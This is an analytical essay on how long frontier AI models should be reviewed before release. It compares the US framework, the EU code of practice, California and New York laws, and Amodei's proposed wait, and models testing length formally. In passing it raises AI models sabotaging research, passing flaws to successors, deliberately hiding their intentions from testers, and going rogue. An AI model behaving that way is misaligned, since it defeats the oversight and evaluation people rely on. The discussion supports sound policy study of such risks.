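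The two interventions also follow no obvious consistent rule. On 22 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no sign of any restriction on it. Similar scores do not make two models equally dangerous, because their safeguards and users may differ. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to such differences.

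### The unpublished framework

The framework was supposed to replace these improvised decisions with a regular process. Officials finished it by 3 August and briefed selected companies the next day, but they did not publish it. Under the order, the benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

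Most of what is known about Trump's AI framework comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During a 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, so no single office would be responsible.

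The government also encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the version they plan to release, which avoids much of the uncertainty about checkpoints. But a developer with a nearly finished model has little else to do before launch, so the review is more likely to delay the release. Sacks's claim that companies can comply without delay would be easier to believe if they could submit earlier versions.

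The framework reportedly also limits which employees can use a model during the review. If this applies to the developer's own researchers, it would reduce the risk that a dangerous model causes harm inside the company, which testing before public release normally does not do. It would also make the review more disruptive for developers, because they use their newest models to help build the next ones.

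Open models are exempt, which leaves the government reviewing models that a company could switch off and not those that nobody can recall.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the White House's cyber office was refusing to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

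This secrecy makes it almost impossible to tell how long reviews have taken since August. There is no public account of how long the government had access to GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have Critical cyber ability. That is close to the length of a 30-day review, but the government's access may have been longer or shorter. Google DeepMind's schedule is better evidence. Its releases that autumn came no more than about 16 days apart on average, so either reviews overlapped, or they took much less than 30 days, or most of these models were never reviewed. The last explanation best fits Sacks's description of the order.

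### Which government tests first

If the American government has exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, other governments have to wait. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that this was already a concern in May, when it was unclear whether a developer that shared a model with the American government for 90 days could also give it to an ally's testers.

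The issue became public in September. A government spokesperson told ITPro, for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that UK AISI had tested Astra before its release, but the institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was reportedly the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist to stay in line with the US administration.

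Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

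The American government has a reason to test first, because if a model can find flaws in its networks, every extra organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. Unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. But UK AISI is among the most experienced testers of these abilities, and testing in turn takes longer than testing at the same time. For example, a 30-day American review and a ten-day British one would take 30 days if they started together and 40 days if the British went second. In the second case, a developer that releases the model on day 30 leaves the British no time to test it before release. The developer may also have to fix the safeguards twice, if the second team finds a weakness that the first one missed.

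The White House withdrew the request little more than two weeks after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a report of 11 October that developers could again give UK AISI early access. This restored the old arrangement, in which the institute gets a model if the developer agrees, so British testers were not guaranteed time with future models.

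### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

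Under that chapter, developers have to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A developer can therefore use a shorter period, but it must have a reason, such as a small risk or a simple test.

The EU's 20 business days are for whoever evaluates the model, which may be the developer's own staff rather than a government tester. Developers must normally also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they cannot find any despite an early search. Apollo had only three days with Astra, but this does not prove a breach, since OpenAI's own teams and other testers had longer.

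The code lets a developer skip the independent evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also have no reason to expect greater risk from differences in the models' design, abilities or safeguards.

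If a developer fully assesses a large model and a month later releases a cheaper one that scores lower on every relevant benchmark, the cheaper model could qualify for the allowance, but a new flagship that scores higher could not. The allowance saves time on minor releases without letting a series of upgrades escape scrutiny, as long as the benchmarks are hard enough to reveal an improvement.

A developer must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model in the EU. The code lets the developer submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent a shorter interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Fifteen business days is three weeks, the same as the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon reaching the top of the rankings and the release of Neon. At that pace, the AI Office could receive the full report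 on one model on the day the next one came out.

Developers must also update a report when something materially undermines its conclusions, such as new tools, further training or a serious incident. If the developer causes the change, it must finish the new assessment before making the change available. For its most capable models, it must provide an updated report at least every six months, though exceptions include a model it will replace within a month. These rules cover outdated reports, which the American order does not mention. But the developer usually decides whether a change is material, and the AI Office can read the report only after the developer has written it.

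European authorities can also struggle to get models in time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in September. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to other organisations. ENISA could still use the older model to look for flaws in European systems, but it would not have been evaluating Anthropic's latest version.

### California and New York

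Two American states have passed laws on frontier models, and neither sets a review period. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

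New York's amended RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Under either law, a developer can spend only one day on outside testing as long as it describes the testing truthfully. The laws could still lengthen evaluations indirectly, because a company may not want to disclose that outside testing was rushed through in a day.

### A wait before the next model

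Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a review that would begin earlier. In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A developer with a much stronger model than before would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

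Amodei's proposal would delay a developer's use of a new model to build the next one, regardless of when the public gets access. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March that is far better at AI research than its predecessor. Under the American order, the government might test the model during March while the company's researchers continued to use it. Under Amodei's proposal, the researchers could not use it to develop its successor until May. Evaluators would have that time to find out whether the model might sabotage research or pass its flaws on to its successor.

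The wait would delay development by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If a successor would take 100 days to build with the new model's help and 150 days without it, researchers would finish 40% of the work during a 60-day wait. The rest would take another 60 days with the new model's help, so the successor would arrive after 120 days instead of 100. The delay grows as AI does more of the research. If building the successor with the old model would take 400 days instead of 150, a 60-day wait would delay it by 45 days.

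| Rule or proposal | Length | What the developer may not do before it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American draft, May 2026 | Up to 90 days | Share the model with other trusted partners | Abandoned |
| American order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Share the model with other trusted partners | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Release the model in the EU | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
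| California and New York | None | Nothing, but a safety report is due by release | Binding, in New York from January 2027 |
| Amodei's proposal | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Use a much stronger model to build the next | Proposal |

Of these, only Amodei's proposal deals directly with a model that is dangerous inside the company. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because anyone can check the date of a public release, but an outsider may not notice when researchers start using a new model to write training code. This is probably why the plan also puts evaluators inside the companies. Someone would still have to decide which models are "much stronger", and a developer could release several moderate upgrades to avoid the wait.

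### The case for a review period

Outside testers get as much time as a developer chooses to give them. With a required minimum, they would not have to bargain for it. Developers could also plan around a known period. They could not do this in June 2026, when Anthropic lost a model three days after launch and OpenAI learned of the government's terms shortly before launching its own. A common period would also reduce the pressure to rush, because a company that tested thoroughly would not fall behind rivals that didn't.

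Governments also have some advantages over private testers. They know about classified threats, can warn the operators of vulnerable systems, and don't need to stay on good terms with a developer to get the next model. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order contains the basic structure for workable regulation but fails to make it mandatory. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law, though it objected to how officials blocked its own.

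### China and the cost of waiting

Sacks and Trump mainly feared that reviews would help China catch up. The American framework applies only to closed models whose developers cooperate with Washington, so a Chinese competitor can release a model without waiting. But the review delays public release by at most 30 days, and the developer can train its next model in the meantime. America's lead in research would shrink much less than its lead in products, unless the limits on employees' access also stop researchers from using the model. The concern about China applies more strongly to Amodei's wait, which is partly meant to slow research.

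Critics also predicted that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Lawfare described this fear but considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. The critics were partly right, since within weeks the government was deciding who could use two companies' models. But it restricted Anthropic's models under export-control law that predated the order, and it limited access to GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI. Officials could have done both without the order, and a clear process might have made them less likely to do so.

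### Arbitrary power and secrecy

Events in June 2026 give more support to the objection that officials can act arbitrarily. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the government could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one, or give political allies early access. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has a similar worry. He told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking procedures.

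There is no proof that politics decided which models the government restricted. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Defense Department at the time, so the suspicion is understandable, but OpenAI soon faced restrictions as well. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A company could then challenge weak evidence, such as a jailbreak that works equally well on older models.

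Keeping the government's hacking benchmark secret is useful because developers could otherwise train models on it, deliberately or by accident, and attackers might learn from its tasks. But this doesn't justify hiding how long a review lasts, which kinds of model it covers or how a company can appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't even know who the trusted partners are. Semafor reported concern that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether 30 days is enough. Researchers could study the FDA's deadlines only because the dates of its drug reviews are on record.

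### Too few testers

A review period is only as good as the people who fill it. Little's law gives a rough idea of how many models the government would have under review at once. If it tested every new OpenAI and Anthropic model for 30 days, it would have on average

30/56 + 30/67 ≈ 1

model under review at any time. Adding Google DeepMind at its pace of autumn 2026 brings the figure to about three. With a 90-day review, it would be nearly nine. Three models at once may be manageable for CAISI with help from other agencies, but nine would require several times as many specialists in hacking, biology and deceptive behavior, who are scarce and whom the developers also want to hire.

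The government already relies on the companies for help. OpenAI sent experts to Washington for the GPT-5.6 tests, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power. This speeds up the work, because developers know their models best, but it makes government testers less independent of the companies they are checking. Reviewing only models with a large jump in ability is cheaper than hiring dozens of people, but it works only if somebody other than the developer checks what counts as a large jump.

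## How much delay is a longer evaluation worth?

Another day of testing is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more harm than people suffer by waiting a day longer for the model. That depends on how likely the model is to have a serious flaw, how fast testers would find it, how much harm it would do, and how much people lose by waiting. Nobody has good figures for these, but a simple calculation still shows which of them matter most, and why a regulator and a developer who agree on every fact can want very different delays.

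### Two errors

Any workable approval rule will lead to some wrongful releases and some needless delays, because a reviewer can prevent all wrongful releases only by approving nothing, and all needless delays only by approving everything immediately.

Needless delay can look prudent at the time. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*, following the economist Charles Manski, describes a regulator who rejects a better drug because the data are still too immature to prove that it is better. Some bad outcomes do not result from anyone's error. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* cites a 2005 study by Carpenter and Ting, who do not necessarily blame the FDA for approving a drug that it later withdraws. The agency made no mistake if it looked properly for side effects and the review could not have detected the one that later appeared.

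The public is less forgiving, and a regulator that expects blame mainly for wrongful release will tend to be slow. FDA officials told investigators for GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) that critical congressional hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made the agency "very cautious and conservative". The law gave the FDA six months to decide. Of the 69 applications from 1975 that it had approved by May 1979, only one met that limit, and approval took 20 months on average. British patients could get propranolol, an important drug for high blood pressure, more than seven years before Americans could.

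Blame can also make a regulator hurry. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies of the FDA in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. One study found that the agency approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthy patient groups and heavy media coverage, presumably because delay became more embarrassing. The evidence is limited, since two research programs produced more than half of the studies. But it suggests that a regulator's caution depends on attention from patient groups and the media, which is a poor guide to how long a review should take.

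### Error rates for different diseases

A more principled approach is to give each error a weight and choose the rule with the lowest expected harm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, did this for drug trials. A conventional trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever the disease. They calculated that the best rate is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the conventional rate, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

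An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the calculation. In slightly different notation, the expected harm is

½(hNα + hn) + ½(sNβ + sNγn)

The first bracket covers a drug that doesn't work and the second a drug that does, and the factors of one half reflect the assumption that each is equally likely. N is the number of patients who have the disease, and n is the number in each half of the trial. α is the probability of approving a useless drug, and β is the probability of rejecting a good one. h is the harm that a useless drug's side effects do to each patient, and s is the harm to a patient who goes without a good drug. The last term is the harm from delay. Each additional trial patient postpones a good drug for everyone, which adds a small fraction γ of the harm of rejecting it.

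Montazerhodjat and Lo measure both harms on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. They set h, the harm of approving a useless drug, at 0.07 for every disease, based on the average harm from medical treatment in the United States. They set s, the harm of rejecting a good drug, at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which already has much better treatments. Per patient, rejecting a good drug is therefore about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but somewhat less harmful for prostate cancer.

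Severity affects the length of the trial as well as the error rate. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each half for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. Chaudhuri and Lo found in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti‐Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks* that epidemics also call for smaller trials when the disease is more infectious and deadly. If each person with Covid-19 infects two others, the best error rate is 7.1% for a treatment and 13.6% for a vaccine.

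These figures are based on a bad drug that is useless and has ordinary side effects, not one as harmful as thalidomide. A small chance of a disaster on that scale would lower the tolerable error rate. For AI models, the counterpart of a disease's severity is what people lose while they wait for a release, which is often modest because they can keep using the previous model.

### When to stop testing a model

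The same reasoning can set the length of a model's evaluation. Suppose that a model has a serious flaw with probability p, and that testers find it by day t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Here λ is the testing rate. At λ = 0.05, a flaw that testers have not yet found has about a 5% chance of turning up each day. Finding the flaw before release averts harm H, assuming that the developer then fixes it or keeps the model back. Each day of delay costs c. The expected net benefit of t days of testing is

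pH(1 − e^(−λt)) − ct

Each day of testing averts less expected harm than the day before, because testers have probably found the flaw already if there is one, but the cost of a day stays the same. The best time to stop is when the two are equal, so that pHλe^(−λt) = c. Solving for t gives

t* = (1/λ) ln(pHλ/c)

If pHλ/c is 1 or less, even the first day costs more than it is worth, and the best time is zero.

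Software engineers have used the same formula since about 1981. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) gives Goel and Okumoto's version, in which H is the extra cost of fixing a fault after release instead of before it, and p is the expected number of faults.

Let p = 0.05, λ = 0.05 a day and H = 2,000c, so the model has a one in 20 chance of a flaw that would do as much harm as 2,000 days of delay. Then pHλ/c = 5, and the best evaluation time is ln(5)/0.05, or about 32 days. These numbers and the variations below are invented, so the result is not a recommendation.

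| Length of testing | Chance of finding the flaw, if it exists | Expected net benefit, measured in days of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 23 |
| 14 days | 50% | 36 |
| 32 days | 80% | 48 |
| 60 days | 95% | 35 |
| 90 days | 99% | 9 |

A 90-day evaluation finds almost every such flaw, but it is worth less than a one-week evaluation because its last two months delay release and find little. Any length from three to six weeks gives more than 90% of the greatest possible benefit, so the choice between 28 and 32 days matters little.

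Changing the inputs has a much larger effect.

| Case | Best length | Share of such flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 32 days | 80% |
| Testing rate doubles | 23 days | 90% |
| Withdrawal after release could avert half the harm | 18 days | 60% |
| Harm is ten times as large | 78 days | 98% |
| Harm is a tenth as large | 0 days | none |
| Flaw has a 1% chance of existing instead of 5% | 0 days | none |

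Once the harm from a flaw is large enough to justify testing, each tenfold increase in that harm adds 46 days to the time worth spending on testing. People's estimates of the harm can easily differ tenfold, which would leave them more than six weeks apart on how long to test.

Faster testing is the most attractive change, since it finds more flaws and saves nine days. But it can also make the best evaluation longer. In this example, testing isn't worth the delay if testers find only 1% of the remaining flaws each day, but 35 days of testing is worthwhile if they find 2%. Doubling the staff would not double the rate, because more people can speed up only some of the work.

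The formula assumes that testers are as productive on the first day as on any other. In practice they spend the first days learning how the model behaves. Awasthi and Chaudhary describe another curve, which the software researcher Ohba proposed, that starts slowly. In the notation here, the probability of finding the flaw by day t becomes

1 − (1 + φt)e^(−φt)

where φ sets the pace. With φ = 0.1 a day, testers still need 20 days on average to find the flaw, as in the original example. But they have only a 4% chance of finding it in three days, instead of 14%, and a 16% chance in a week, instead of 30%. The best length rises slightly, to 36 days, and an evaluation of one or two days is worse than none. This seems closer to what Apollo experienced with GPT-6 Astra. If it is, the shortest access windows achieve even less than their length suggests.

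The calculation also shows that blame can make a reviewer test for longer. In the original example, a regulator that felt the whole harm of a wrongful release but only a tenth of the loss from delay would test for 78 days instead of 32. A developer has the opposite bias. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a company that counts only part of the harm its AI model does to society. A company that bore the full loss from delay but only a tenth of the harm would not test at all.

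Real developers do test, and they have reasons to beyond this calculation, such as their reputation and fear of a disaster. They also share the losses from delay with users, rather than bearing them all. But both biases are probably real, so neither a cautious regulator's preferred review nor a company's schedule is good evidence of how long a review should last.

### Where AI models differ from drugs

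A patient with pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a high risk that a drug is useless, because the patient would also benefit if it works. With an AI model, the harm can fall on people who never chose it. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer whether or not they have ever used AI. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws warned that models which "go rogue" would put essential systems at risk. H has to include all of the people who could be harmed in these ways. A warning label lets doctors and patients decide whether to use a risky drug, but it wouldn't protect people who had no say in whether a model was used.

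A developer that hosts a model can also switch it off for everyone within hours, whereas the FDA took years to get the drug Makena off the market. In the example, the option to withdraw the model reduces the best length of testing from 32 days to 18. A developer that publishes the weights loses that option and needs the full 32 days. The option is worth less if the harm happens quickly.

A drug company has a patent, so patients usually can't get the same drug elsewhere while the FDA reviews it, but an AI developer's rivals may release a model with similar abilities in the meantime. If half the harm would happen anyway through a rival's model, delay prevents only the other half, and the best length is again 18 days. If four fifths would happen anyway, the best length is zero.

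The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. Commey studies how long it takes people to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds, whether by stealing it, copying it through its outputs or using a competitor's. The baseline case assumes that this takes sophisticated attackers 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. At that rate, an attacker has about a 7.5% chance of getting a substitute during a 30-day delay and a 61% chance over a year. The existence of rivals is therefore a better argument against withholding a model indefinitely than against testing it for a month. However, Commey's averages are assumptions, and the leading developers have recently released comparable models within weeks of one another.

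Delaying an AI model withholds its benefits, as delaying a drug does, but some of those benefits are protection against the model itself, because software makers can use it to fix their products before attackers exploit them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a race between defender and attacker. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks until all users have installed it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, and can sometimes get one by studying the patch. If both sides receive a better model on the same day, attacks become more frequent and the defender is hardly better off, because the attacker still has less to do.

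Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for defenders with Claude Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which would have led to about a fifth fewer attacks than releasing it to everyone at once. Anthropic restricted access for nine weeks. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

The 24 weeks should not be taken literally. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts to estimate how good each model was at each step, and they set the harm from delay within the range where the answer would be interesting. Their calculation includes only two software flaws, and with one flaw the best head start falls to 12 weeks. Their point about the order of access is more convincing. If the defenders who need a model most already have it, each further day before public release does less harm. Halving c in the original example raises the best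 length of testing to 46 days, and testers can work while the defenders make repairs. However, wider early access raises the risk of a leak.

Finally, some flaws appear only when very many people use a model, as with rare side effects of drugs. If testing could never find half of the serious flaws, the best evaluation length would fall to 18 days, and testers would find 30% of all serious flaws. It would make more sense to watch the released model closely than to keep looking for problems that testing can't reveal. GAO similarly suggested in 1980 that monitoring drugs after approval might replace some clinical testing, provided that the FDA could withdraw or restrict a drug quickly.

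### The case for short testing

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, described the common objection to long reviews in an interview with Tews (2026), *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* He said many people thought 90 days was "basically an eternity" in AI, and that a colleague had counted roughly six model releases in one such period. The count alone is not much of an argument against long reviews, because if each of those models had been as dangerous as the worst case in the last table, a long review of each would have been justified.

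A better argument is that such models differ little from one another. When a developer releases a model every few weeks, most are modest upgrades, which are less likely to have a serious flaw that their predecessors lacked. In the example, no delay is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is 1%. The developer can switch off a hosted model, and testers can keep working on it after release. Delay, however, is certain to deprive everyone who would have used the model of its benefits, including people who would have used it to defend themselves. A country that delayed every upgrade for months would lose a good deal, and its competitors might not wait.

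### The case for long testing

The best argument for a long evaluation of a model with a new and dangerous ability is that H is an average, and a small chance of catastrophe can account for most of it. Suppose the flaw would probably do the harm in the original example, but has a 1% chance of doing a thousand times as much. The average harm is about 11 times as large, and the best length rises from 32 days to 80. A long evaluation can therefore be worthwhile even if disaster is unlikely, provided testers would have a fair chance of finding the cause.

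That last condition is often the least likely to hold. If a model deliberately hides its intentions, testers who repeat the same experiments for 80 days may learn no more than they did in the first week. High stakes are then a better reason to improve the tests, or not to release the model at all, than to add more weeks of testing.

A common rule would also weaken the objection about domestic rivals, but not the one about foreign rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that requiring companies to be open about their safety practices is no longer enough.

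### Why no fixed period makes a release safe

In *A Buffer Is Not a Cure*, Rob T. Lee (robtlee73), chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, argues against looking for the right length of delay. He thinks too much software is exposed for any delay to make a powerful hacking model safe. Lee compares the American government's 30-day review to a hurricane warning, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't stop the storm. Attackers can find flaws in a program without seeing its source code, and the next model will find flaws that this one missed. An attacker might even take a job at one of the trusted organisations to get early access. Rural hospitals and small utilities, which most need the warning, are likely to get the model last.

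A rough calculation supports Lee. Commey points out that early access gives defenders a real head start only if they have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate d and attackers find a substitute at rate a, the chance of this within a window of length τ is

d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)τ))

Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for the software industry to repair a flaw. Using that figure for defenders and Commey's 1.05 years for attackers, the chance that defenders will be ready in time is 37% with a 30-day window and 70% with a 90-day one. Even with no limit on the window, it is only 86%, because some attackers find a substitute first.

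This is a good argument against treating the end of a review as proof of safety, but the length still matters. The difference between 37% and 70% could keep computers working in many hospitals. The argument does suggest that when a review ends should depend on what testers have learned as well as how long they have worked. In the original example, 32 days without finding a flaw reduces the chance that one exists from 5% to about 1%, while a week reduces it only to 3.6%. A fixed minimum would still protect testers from a developer in a hurry. But if they are still finding serious problems on the last day, as UK AISI was with GPT-5.6's safeguards, the review should continue.
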